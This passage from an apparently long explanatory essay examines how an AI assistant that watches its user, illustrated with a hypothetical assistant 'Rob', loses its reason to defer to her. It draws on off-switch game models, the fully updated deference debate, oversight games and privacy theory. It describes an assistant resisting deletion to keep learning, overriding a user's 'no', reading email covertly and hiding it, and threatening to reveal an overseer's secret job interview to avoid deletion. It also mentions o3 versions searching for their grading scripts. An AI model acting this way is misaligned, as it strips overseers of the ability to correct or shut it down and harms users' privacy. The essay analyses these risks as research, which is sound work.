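The researchers would also have to vary the goal. A Rob that only counts rooms, and knows that Alice never cancels, should leave the inbox closed in all three cases. If it reads her mail as often as a Rob that serves her preferences, the preference-sensitive goal isn't causing the reading. Stating the goal in a prompt might not be enough, since a model can follow an instruction without having been shaped by it. A more convincing test would train copies of one model on different rewards and track how often each opens the inbox during training.

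Some AI systems already show parts of this surveillance behavior. Woodward and colleagues' assistants learned to follow their partners around a grid without being rewarded for it, and versions of o3 searched for the scripts that graded them. But neither had to choose between asking a person and reading that person's private messages.

Evidence could also come from products in use. Meta says that Muse shows people a complete audit trail of its actions. If the trail includes every message Muse reads, researchers could check, with users' permission, whether Muse reads more when a decision is close and stops once further reading couldn't change the decision. They could also look for requests for access that the task doesn't obviously require, such as Rob asking for Alice's sleep data before it books a hotel. They would still have to rule out that the company had trained the assistant to ask.

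## What happens to deference once the AI can predict its overseer?

An assistant that has read Alice's email, watched her screen and seen her sleep data may be able to predict most of her decisions. That weakens its reason for *deference*, or letting the overseer decide what the AI does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off.

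### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It can act immediately, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot and the human get the same payoff, but only the human knows U.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if the human presses the switch |
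|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | U | U |
| Announces the action and waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is what it expects from waiting minus what it expects from the better of its other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is an average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

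A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and zero otherwise, so on average it yields at least as much as always acting or never acting, and Δ is never negative. If the robot's beliefs allow U to be either positive or negative, Δ is positive and waiting is better than both alternatives. In the base hotel example, waiting yields 18 and booking immediately yields 10, so Δ is 8.

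This works only because the human's choice gives the robot information about U. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would do so whether the robot's action was good or bad, so the robot would gain nothing by staying exposed to it. A robot that treats its overseer as a random hazard likewise has no reason to keep the switch working.

### How watching uses up the incentive

Δ shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. Suppose the hotel's average value to Alice stays at 10 while Rob narrows the range of possible values.

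| What Rob thinks the hotel is worth to Alice | Booking immediately | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Δ does not depend on how Rob became more certain. In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from what the human does with the switch, and has no other source like Alice's inbox. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They write that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

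Each unit of value that Rob gains by watching Alice reduces its incentive to defer by one unit, although this is an inference from the model. If Alice always chooses correctly and asking her carries no penalty, deferring gives Rob 18 on average, whatever it knew beforehand. Acting alone gives it 10 plus the value of whatever it has found out.

The earlier message tells Rob only whether the hotel is worth more or less than 10 to Alice. That message was worth 7.5, so it leaves an average Δ of 0.5. If the value is above 10, Rob knows she would agree, and deferring adds nothing. If it is below 10, there is still a one in five chance that she would like the hotel, so deferring adds 1 on average.

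Suppose again that answering a question takes 2 units of Alice's time. Before reading the message, Rob should ask, because asking is worth 16 and booking blind is worth 10. After reading it, Rob should never ask, because her answer is worth at most 1. Alice used to decide every booking and now decides none, even though Rob's goal hasn't changed and it expects to serve her better than before, since acting alone on the clue is worth 17.5.

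Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that a robot that knows U exactly is indifferent between asking and acting, so even a tiny downside to asking is enough to stop it from asking. They also point out that people wouldn't want a robot that always asked. An assistant that checked before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would be practically useless. Some loss of deference therefore makes an assistant better, which makes it hard to say how much is too much.

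Developers could try to keep Δ high by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of U. More doubt made the robot more willing to wait, but past a certain point it also made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Hearing a "no" and obeying it

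So far Alice has always made the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

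The term π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, so it measures how well the human's decisions track U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is what the robot gains from the human's judgement, and the second part is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random.

Watching Alice reduces σ², which shrinks the first part but not necessarily the second. Suppose Rob becomes certain that a hotel is worth 10 to her, and knows that she mistakenly turns down such hotels 12% of the time. Deferring would then lose 1.2 on average, so certainty gives Rob a reason to avoid letting her decide, whereas with a perfectly rational Alice it only made Rob indifferent to her decision.

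Neth shows how small the chance of a mistake can be. Take the earlier case where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so that booking immediately is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. On average the hotel is worth 45 if she wants it, which is 90% likely, and −5 if she doesn't. If there is a probability ε that her answer is the opposite of what she really wants, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

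This falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2%, compared with a threshold of about 31% in the base example. So the more Rob learns in favour of a booking, the fewer mistakes by Alice it takes for him to stop deferring to her.

This seems to conflict with Good's theorem, which implies that Rob should still want to hear her answer. Neth explains this by distinguishing between learning what someone says and being bound by it. Rob can still book after a "no" if it only listens, but not if it defers.

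Suppose ε is 2%. Deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. If she said no, Rob would think there was an 84% chance that she meant it. But booking a hotel she doesn't want leaves her only 5 worse off on average, whereas missing one she does want leaves her 45 worse off. Rob would therefore book the hotel despite believing that she probably meant her "no".

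Rob can have an incentive to collect information about Alice even after losing the incentive to obey her. Rob may listen to everything she says and still go ahead with a booking she objects to.

Misleading answers are also hard to eliminate. Better microphones could keep Rob from mishearing Alice, but people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. An AI that assumed they never did would deal with them badly.

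Neth accepts that if Rob's initial beliefs are sensible, it can look reasonable for him to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, or that would do little harm to ignore. But the off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe even if designers got the AI's goal wrong, and giving the AI the right initial beliefs is presumably as hard as giving it the right goal. Neth applies the same reasoning to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI were confident enough that people would approve, it could go ahead without asking.

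### Fully updated deference

The most disputed version of this worry is the *problem of fully updated deference*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, raised it as an objection to the assistance games developed by Russell's group at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

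Suppose an AI thinks that people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. A guess has an even chance of being wrong, whereas if the AI lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, which may score better. With a million possibilities left instead of two, a guess would be much worse, and being switched off would look better still.

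But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. By its own estimate, this is better than either guessing now or being switched off. Once it has nothing more to learn, it will behave as if its goal were fixed, even if some uncertainty remains. If the rule it used to learn from people was faulty, that goal will be wrong, and the AI will have no more reason to accept correction than if its designers had written the wrong goal by hand.

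The argument also applies before the AI has finished learning, because the AI can foresee that its choices will improve. Suppose Alice gets 15 from each hotel she chooses herself, while Rob can currently get her only 10, and she wants to delete Rob. If Rob considered only the next booking, it would agree. But suppose it makes one booking a week and expects to reach 18 after a month of reading her email. Keeping Rob would then lose Alice 5 on each of the first four bookings and gain her 3 on each of the other 48 that year, a net gain of 124. If Rob looks a year ahead, it therefore has a reason to resist deletion today.

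Freedman and Gleave have a similar example with 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action worth −1, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot stays on because it might find an action worth 1 in the remaining 99 rounds. In this case, a simple remedy is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If the human still says "shut down", the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer.

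### Whether a good prior solves the problem

The main reply to the argument is that, in the example with 52 bookings, Alice would be worse off if she deleted Rob, provided that Rob really would reach 18. An AI that learns correctly, and whose prior (its beliefs before seeing any evidence) includes what people really want, will resist being switched off only when switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards. The danger comes from *misspecification*, where the prior leaves out the truth or the AI misreads the evidence.

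In the exchange, Russell similarly replies that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave zero probability to the true one. Otherwise it would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that continuing to observe is itself an action, which the AI should propose to people unless it is sure they would allow it. He also argues that even if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably much more than they would achieve by themselves.

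Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would leave the AI with values far from human ones. If someone did find a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the AI off, but it still wouldn't let anyone do so.

Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side, and says the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected. A small error in the AI's goal can do a lot of harm, though Russell seems to assume otherwise in giving his 99.9% figure. If Rob knew everything about Alice's taste in hotels except that she needs quiet, that one gap could still keep her awake every night.

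More surveillance doesn't fix this kind of error and may make it worse. Suppose Alice always books cheap hotels because her employer audits her expenses, and Rob's learning rule treats every booking as a sign of what she enjoys. Each old receipt Rob finds makes it more confident that she loves cheap hotels. Gleave gives a similar example in a comment on his post with Freedman. An AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream might conclude that they asked for chocolate because they were reluctant to admit to such plain tastes.

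By this argument, uncertainty about human preferences can't serve as a permanent backup in case the learning rule is wrong, because the uncertainty runs out as the AI learns. It might still help for a while, particularly if the AI has a lot left to learn, but surveillance shortens that period by helping the AI learn faster.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, wants systems that accept human redirection even if their code contains some errors. MIRI's announcement of this work, *New paper*, explains that obedience to a shutdown command might depend on one small, verified module rather than on an entire prior or reward function being right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design in which deference doesn't depend on uncertainty.

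Freedman and Gleave are somewhat more optimistic about robots that do rely on uncertainty. In their examples, the robots that disobeyed mostly paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. This gives some protection against an immediate disaster, but it doesn't protect Alice from being watched, because such a robot would look for more information about her instead of shutting down.

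### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but real assistants often know things their users don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when both sides have private information.

They prove that the AI can always defer without losing anything if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that the AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The second result holds because, wherever the AI would have waited, it can work out what the human would have decided and do that instead. In the hotel example, Alice's only private information is how much she wants the room. If Rob could learn this perfectly, he would learn nothing more from her decision.

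The same is true if Alice can tell Rob everything she knows. Thorough questioning can remove the need for deference just as surveillance can, although when questioned, Alice at least knows what she has told Rob.

Between these extremes, the results are less intuitive. In one example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system is running. The assistant has one of two scripts, A or B, and only the assistant knows which. Every combination of version and script is equally likely, and not running the script is worth zero.

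| Operating system | Value of running script A | Value of running script B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask, and for the user to agree only if the number starts with 2. This gives an average of 1.

If the user can see the full version number, the assistant does best to run script A without asking and to ask only about script B. The user then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the others, for an average of 4/3. Asking every time would give only 7/6, because the user wouldn't know which script each question was about. When the assistant asks only about B, the user can infer from being asked that the assistant has script B.

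So the better-informed user gets asked less often, and a user running version 1.1 with script A loses 2 without having any say. In the model, both sides accept this because the plan is best on average.

Garber and colleagues also found cases where an assistant with less information defers less, so keeping Rob ignorant doesn't guarantee that it will consult Alice more. Giving Alice a more detailed view of what Rob is doing doesn't guarantee this either. Garber and colleagues assume a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

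*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. Its model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which addresses when to use limited human oversight, not what people want.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is broken. On that belief, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts that she would say yes, so it grabs the item without asking and brings down the shelf.

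In this example, the robot shares the operator's goals and correctly predicts her answer, but that answer is based on her ignorance. If the two had agreed that the robot would ask only when it saw danger, the question would be a warning, and she would stop the robot. Tong suggests designing systems so that questions carry this kind of meaning, for instance by making them rare. On this view, the robot shouldn't ask the operator about everything, because she would stop paying attention to its questions.

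Knowing more about the overseer can also make asking more attractive. In Tong's example, the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator would mind the accident. If she treats questions as warnings, asking about a broken bracket gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. If the robot learned that she would definitely mind, the gain would rise to 740. This is partly because Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask, and can't leave the item on the shelf. Rob, by contrast, could book another hotel if it found out that one was unsafe.

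### When a person can't change the robot's mind

A robot that is confident about what someone wants may also misread what they do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a human and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. There are two possible shapes: a wide one, which needs both blocks at the side, and a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Only the human knows which shape is wanted, and the human moves first.

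Suppose the robot interprets each move as if the human were building alone. A block at the side is the only correct move for the wide shape, but one of two equally good moves for the tall shape, so seeing it doubles the robot's odds that the human wants the wide shape. If the robot began 75% sure that the human wanted the tall shape, it is still 60% sure after this move, so it puts a block on top, completing the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the tall shape, the human cannot get the wide one.

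Rob could get into the same position by studying Alice's old bookings. Suppose Rob is 75% sure from these bookings that she wants a hotel in the city centre, but this time she wants one in the suburbs. She spends a while looking at a suburban hotel, which she does every time she wants the suburbs and half the time she wants the centre. Rob is still 60% sure that she wants the centre, so it books a hotel there.

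Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the human's moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the tall shape, and knew that the robot was watching, would put a block on top, because the robot would then be sure to respond correctly. A block at the side must therefore mean that the human wants the wide shape. In the limit where the human chooses perfectly, the robot learns which shape the human wants from a single move, however confident it was beforehand.

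The proof covers games in which each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling, and the only demonstration is the example with two shapes. The result also requires the human to know that the robot is watching. If Alice doesn't know that Rob is watching her, Rob would be wrong to read her browsing as a message. She could still tell Rob that she wants the suburbs, but only if Rob asks before booking or she finds out in time to object.

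## Would an AI that serves our preferences respect our wish for privacy?

Most people don't want anyone to read their messages or track what they look at online. This suggests a simple reply to the worry about surveillance. If Rob's goal is to satisfy Alice's preferences, and she prefers privacy, then Rob already has a reason to stay out of her inbox and doesn't need a separate rule against spying.

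The reply works if Rob knows exactly how much Alice minds being watched and gives that full weight. In practice Rob has to estimate how much she minds, usually before it knows her well.

### Reading Alice's email without asking

Suppose again that asking Alice about the hotel takes 2 units of her time and is worth 16, while learning the same thing from her email is worth 18 if she doesn't mind and 20 less if she does. If Rob thinks she minds with probability p, the expected value of reading her email is 18 − 20p. This is more than 16 whenever p is below 0.1, and in that case Rob reads her email without asking.

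At p = 0.05, Rob expects 17 from reading. But if Alice minds, she gets −2 on average, which is worse for her than if Rob had booked nothing. The same thing happens if Rob has 1,000 customers and 50 of them mind. Reading everyone's email saves 2,000 units of time and harms those 50 people by 1,000 units in total, so Rob is correct to calculate a net gain.

A stronger dislike lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If Alice's dislike of the reading were 200, Rob would still do it when p was below 0.01.

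Rob could ask whether she minds. For a single booking, this is pointless if it takes the same 2 units of her time as asking about the hotel, because he could just ask about the hotel. But one answer about privacy can cover many bookings. If each reading makes her worse off by another 20 units, asking permission once is better than reading without it when Rob expects to make at least three bookings at p = 0.05, or at least twelve at p = 0.01. So the reply is stronger for an assistant that expects to work for someone for years, as long as it plans that far ahead.

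Rob may also misjudge p. If Alice doesn't know that Rob reads her email, she can't complain about it, and Rob may take her silence as a sign that she doesn't mind. How much she discloses can mislead Rob too. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes *privacy fatigue*, in which people get so tired of managing their privacy that they stop trying and disclose more.

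Suppose three in ten people mind, and Alice clicked "allow" when she installed Rob. Rob assumes that everyone who doesn't mind would click it, but that only one in five people who mind would. It therefore estimates p, the probability that Alice minds, at about 8% and starts reading. If fatigue leads three in five people who mind to click, p should be about 20%, and Rob should have asked.

### Losses that Rob may not count

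Rob might know that Alice minds and still leave most of her loss out of the calculation. Suppose it counts only the distress she would feel on finding out, and there is a one in twenty chance that she will. The expected loss is then 1 instead of 20, so reading is worth 17 and beats asking. If Rob hides what it does so that she can't find out, reading is worth the full 18. An AI that cares about Alice's distress, but not about her wish to be left alone, therefore has a reason to spy on her and hide it.

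This would be a mistake about what she wants. People generally want their partners to be faithful, not just to seem faithful, and Alice may likewise want Rob to stay out of her email even if she would never know. If θ includes that wish, Rob gains nothing by hiding that he read it.

A Rob that wants five stars has no such reason to avoid watching Alice. She can mark it down only for what she discovers, so her wish for privacy matters to it only through the risk of a bad rating. The preference-for-privacy reply therefore doesn't apply to this Rob. It also doesn't help much with a Rob that follows commands, unless Alice thinks to forbid each kind of watching or Rob infers that she would want to.

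Rob may also count Alice's loss in full and find that other people's gains outweigh it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) gives an example of how knowing more about its users could help an AI. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user plan how to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the target of such a plan and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics that a bully could use just as well. An AI that knew its users better could help victims and refuse bullies, but Mattsson and colleagues note that this creates a conflict between safety and privacy.

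In the hotel example, suppose that reading Alice's email would also spare 40 other people a loss of 1 each. If Rob serves all of them and simply adds up the results, reading is worth 18 − 20 + 40 = 38, even though Alice certainly minds. Her wish for privacy counts against reading the email, but the benefits to other people can outweigh it.

Other people can lose out too, such as Alice's friends, who never agreed to let Rob read the messages they sent her. Suppose Alice doesn't mind, but two of her friends would each lose 3. Counting their losses lowers the value of reading to 12, so Rob should ask Alice about the hotel instead. If Rob's goal were only what Alice wants, he would read the messages unless she cared about her friends' privacy herself.

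Rob can learn about people whose messages it never sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* describes a debate about *group privacy*, which partly concerns what others can infer about everyone who shares a feature. If Rob works for a few of Alice's colleagues and learns that their employer audits expenses, it also learns something about Alice, who had no chance to refuse.

### What privacy protects

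We can assign Alice a loss of 20 units without specifying what she has lost. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of privacy, and the main accounts differ on whether she loses anything when the watcher has only good intentions toward her.

Some define privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison held that a person has perfect privacy when completely inaccessible to others. One objection is that someone who has fallen into a crevasse is inaccessible, but we wouldn't normally say they are enjoying their privacy. Alan Westin's influential 1967 account avoids this objection by defining privacy as people's control over when and how much others learn about them. Charles Fried adds that friendship depends on this control, because people tell close friends things they don't tell everybody.

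On the control account, Alice loses something as soon as Rob works out from her late-night orders that she sleeps badly, because she might have preferred to disclose this herself or keep it private. Even a benevolent watcher would therefore violate her privacy unless she had agreed to be watched.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* is more permissive in some cases and stricter in others. It holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Register and colleagues use the example of a doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's health. The patient shared the information willingly, but the doctor broke the rule of confidentiality under which it was shared. Similarly, Alice might be happy for her physiotherapist to know about her back and for Rob to know about her appointments, but still object if Rob told the hotel why she needed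 a firm mattress.

Nissenbaum would judge a breach of the norms by its effect on the purposes of the setting and on people's wider interests, so a benevolent Rob might sometimes be justified in breaking them. Her theory is harder to apply where the norms are still forming. James Rule objects that privacy norms change quickly and that people disagree about them, and both are true of the norms for software that reads its owner's mail.

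The republican account is about power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A horse whose rider lets it wander freely is still under the rider's control. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies this to privacy, arguing that people who lose it may have come under somebody's power even if they never notice and suffer no interference. *Domination*, in this sense, explains what can be wrong with perfectly concealed surveillance better than any account based on distress. According to *A new approach to the right to privacy*, the European Court of Human Rights seems to accept this reasoning in complex data cases, where it is often hard to show concrete harm to a particular person.

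Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a benevolent superintelligent AI would dominate people. This would be true even if the AI asked people what they wanted and then did it, because they could not stop it if it ignored their answer. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom partly because they can overthrow it. Sparrow expects people to pander to such an AI, as pets try to please their owners.

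Alice can delete Rob, her present assistant, so it doesn't dominate her in this way. But if she could no longer delete Rob, it would dominate her however well it treated her.

### A watcher that means well

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope God doesn't exist, since God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could prevent it. Many people who value freedom don't hope for that. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stepping in for the right reasons, as a good parent does.

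Luck's main example is a future in which humans become so decadent that they plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. Luck thinks a friendly AI that stopped them would be better than one that could never act against human interests. Luck may well be right, but this view weakens the preference-for-privacy reply, because an AI that may override people's wishes for good enough reasons could presumably override their wish for privacy too. Luck also doubts that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to trust with this power.

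The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2022) use the same comparison with God in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* to argue that there is no moral right to privacy at all. An all-knowing God would violate such a right more thoroughly than anyone else could, yet believers don't accuse God of doing so. Persson and Savulescu explain this by arguing that only the means of getting information, and the uses people make of it, can be wrong, because acquiring information is something that happens to a person. If you come across someone lying naked in the street, for example, you can't help seeing them, but you can choose whether to go on staring.

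They also imagine people with X-ray vision or the power to read minds at a glance, who would learn everything about us without touching our bodies or property. Rob is in a similar position when it uses a calendar Alice chose to share to infer that she has a bad back. On this view, the inference violates no right, although opening her private email might.

However, the comparison is not very close, because Rob's inferences are computations that its designers can leave out or switch off, whereas a passer-by can't help forming beliefs about what is in front of them. So even if Persson and Savulescu are right about people, their argument does little to excuse Rob's designers.

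Lundgren's main reply in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2025) is that a perfectly good being able to limit its own knowledge would do so wherever somebody's right required it. If it still knew everything, that would show only that other considerations had overridden the right. Lundgren adds that privacy may hold only between humans, so that neither God nor a dog can violate it. In *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state*, Elliott and Soifer (2017) agree that God seems to violate people's privacy constantly, but think that God has both an excuse and a justification. *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy* argues instead that people have a right to privacy, even against God, because they have a right to moral autonomy.

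If Alice has a right to privacy, Rob shouldn't treat her privacy as just another number to subtract. Rob would need a strong reason to read her email, and an expected saving of 2 units of time is hardly a strong reason. A Rob that maximises preference satisfaction has no such requirement unless its designers add one.

It is also unclear whether software counts as an observer. Register and colleagues distinguish *weak access*, in which a system acquires information about someone, from *strong access*, in which an observer perceives or understands that information. They suggest that either understanding or conscious experience could be enough for strong access, and that AI agents may soon meet the standard for understanding. If Rob has only weak access, it may not reduce Alice's privacy just by reading her messages. It can still harm her by showing them to someone else or by using them in a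 decision about her. For example, a mortgage program can turn her down without any human seeing her file.

### A model detailed enough to steer someone

Another argument is that a detailed model of a person threatens her autonomy, even if its owner is kind and never reveals anything. If Rob suggests an earlier train, Alice can refuse. But suppose Rob can simulate her so well that it finds the exact wording and moment in the evening that will make her agree. Rob would still only be making a suggestion, but Alice would have no chance of refusing it. On this argument, people value privacy partly because it keeps others from knowing them well enough to control them.

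People usually limit what others know about them by limiting contact. This works less well against an AI that can infer a great deal from a few harmless conversations, or from studying other people.

Critics of the argument doubt that people need privacy from a being that means them well. Many religious believers seem happy with a God who knows everything about them. People in villages have often had far less privacy than modern city-dwellers, and extreme privacy may contribute to loneliness. But many people who moved from a village to a city say they did so to get away from neighbours who knew all their business. They may have disliked being judged by people who only half understood them, and an AI might understand them properly and not judge. Still, the examples of believers and villagers don't settle the question, because an AI, unlike a neighbour, could test ten thousand versions of a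 request before making it.

Consent matters here. Someone who goes to a doctor for help with an addiction wants the doctor to change their behaviour, and may be glad if the doctor understands them very well. The objection is to an AI that steers people, without their knowledge, towards things they didn't ask for.

An AI's ignorance of human minds can also protect people when its goal is slightly wrong. Suppose Rob's goal is for Alice to feel that it has carried out her request. If Rob had a complete model of her brain, it might find that stimulating certain neurons is the most reliable method, whereas with a crude model it would probably have to book her a decent hotel. This is one reason to consider limiting an AI's models of human minds, even when more detailed ones would make it more helpful.

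### What watching does to the people watched

People may behave differently when they know that an AI is observing them. The philosopher Stanley Benn noted that having to see our own actions through someone else's eyes can change how we regard those actions. If an overseer starts acting for an audience, her behavior becomes less reliable evidence of what she wants.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested whether people describe themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. In studies with 13,342 participants, they told some people that an AI would assess them for a job or a college place, and others that a person would. In one study of 513 people, those expecting an AI rated their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82), partly because they believed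 an AI would value analytical qualities more.

In another study, people who expected an AI to assess them also described themselves as more analytical than people who expected no assessment, which suggests that the AI was getting a distorted picture. Most of the studies used imaginary applications, but a noisier test with 278 freelancers applying for an advertised job found a difference in the same direction.

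Job applicants want to impress whoever assesses them, while Alice mostly wants a good hotel, so she has less reason to pretend. But she might still guess wrongly about what Rob pays attention to. If she thinks Rob treats every click as a sign of what she wants, she may stop clicking on hotels she is only curious about.

People may also resent being watched. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, had students think up ideas for a theme park over video calls while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them. The monitor then told them they weren't producing enough ideas. Students who thought the monitor was an AI criticised the surveillance more and did worse on the task. In other experiments, people felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human, and said they were more likely to resist.

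The experiments compared two kinds of surveillance, so they can't show how people would have behaved without any surveillance. The effects were also smaller when Schlund and Zitek described the algorithm as a way to help people develop rather than to evaluate them. This is somewhat encouraging for personal assistants, since they are meant to help.

The risk may be more serious when people are overseeing an AI, which these experiments didn't involve. Suppose Alice and her employer want to discuss by email whether to replace Rob, but they know that Rob reads their email. They may leave out their strongest criticisms or avoid the subject. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly ruled in 1983 that citizens who can't tell what others know about them may be less free to make their own plans and decisions. Overseers probably need somewhere to discuss an AI without the AI seeing what they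 say.

### Leverage and disclosure

Knowledge of an overseer can also give an AI power over her directly. Suppose Rob reads Alice's messages to find her travel dates and discovers that she has a secret interview with a competitor. If she later tries to delete Rob, it could threaten to tell her employer about the interview. A Rob that served her preferences would not want to do this, but a Rob with a slightly wrong goal might, and so might anyone who got hold of its records. Even without a threat, Alice could decide not to delete Rob in case it told her employer.

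More surprisingly, an AI that is entirely on someone's side can harm her just because others know it could reveal what she is like. Mattsson and colleagues prove this with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, and chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. Each pair in the table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

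| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. So it chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether she is strong or weak.

An AI now joins the game. It can identify her type and prove it publicly, and it acts to maximize her payoff. If she is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away and she gets 3. The attacker expects this, so if the AI reveals nothing, the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI never reveals that she is weak.

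Alice could be in this position with a fraudster who wants to know whether she checks her bank statements. If Rob is known to vouch for careful customers, the fraudster will take its silence about Alice as a sign that she is an easy target. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the defender would get her original 2 back if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Rob could also avoid the problem by never finding out whether Alice checks her statements, as long as the fraudster knows this.

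## Can information gathering be priced or capped?

An AI that misjudges how much Alice minds being watched needs outside restraint. People could subtract a penalty from its score for whatever it learns about her, or limit what it may learn. Krause and Horvitz (2010), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, worked out both approaches for a web search engine, which can better guess what people are looking for if it knows a little about them.

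### Putting a price on facts

Krause and Horvitz start with a list of facts that the engine might learn about a user, such as their age group or whether they have made the same search before. For any set A of these facts, the utility U(A) is the information gain, meaning how far the facts reduce the engine's uncertainty about which page the user wants. The cost C(A) combines how easily someone could identify the user from the facts with how sensitive people consider each one. The engine looks for the set with the highest value of

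U(A) − λ × C(A)

where λ converts privacy into the same units as usefulness. If λ is zero, the engine takes every fact that helps, and as λ rises it takes fewer. In the other version, the engine maximises U(A) but may consider only sets whose cost is at most some limit B.

For Rob, U(A) can be the value of the information to the booking. Suppose Rob can either read the old message, which is worth 7.5, or read it and also look at Alice's sleep data, which together are worth the full 8. The penalty is 1 for the message alone and 3 for both. The table shows Rob's net gain for the hotel, and for a flat where everything is worth ten times as much.

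| What Rob learns | Hotel, λ = 2 | Hotel, λ = 8 | Flat, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The message | 5.5 | −0.5 | 73 |
| The message and the sleep data | 2 | −16 | 74 |

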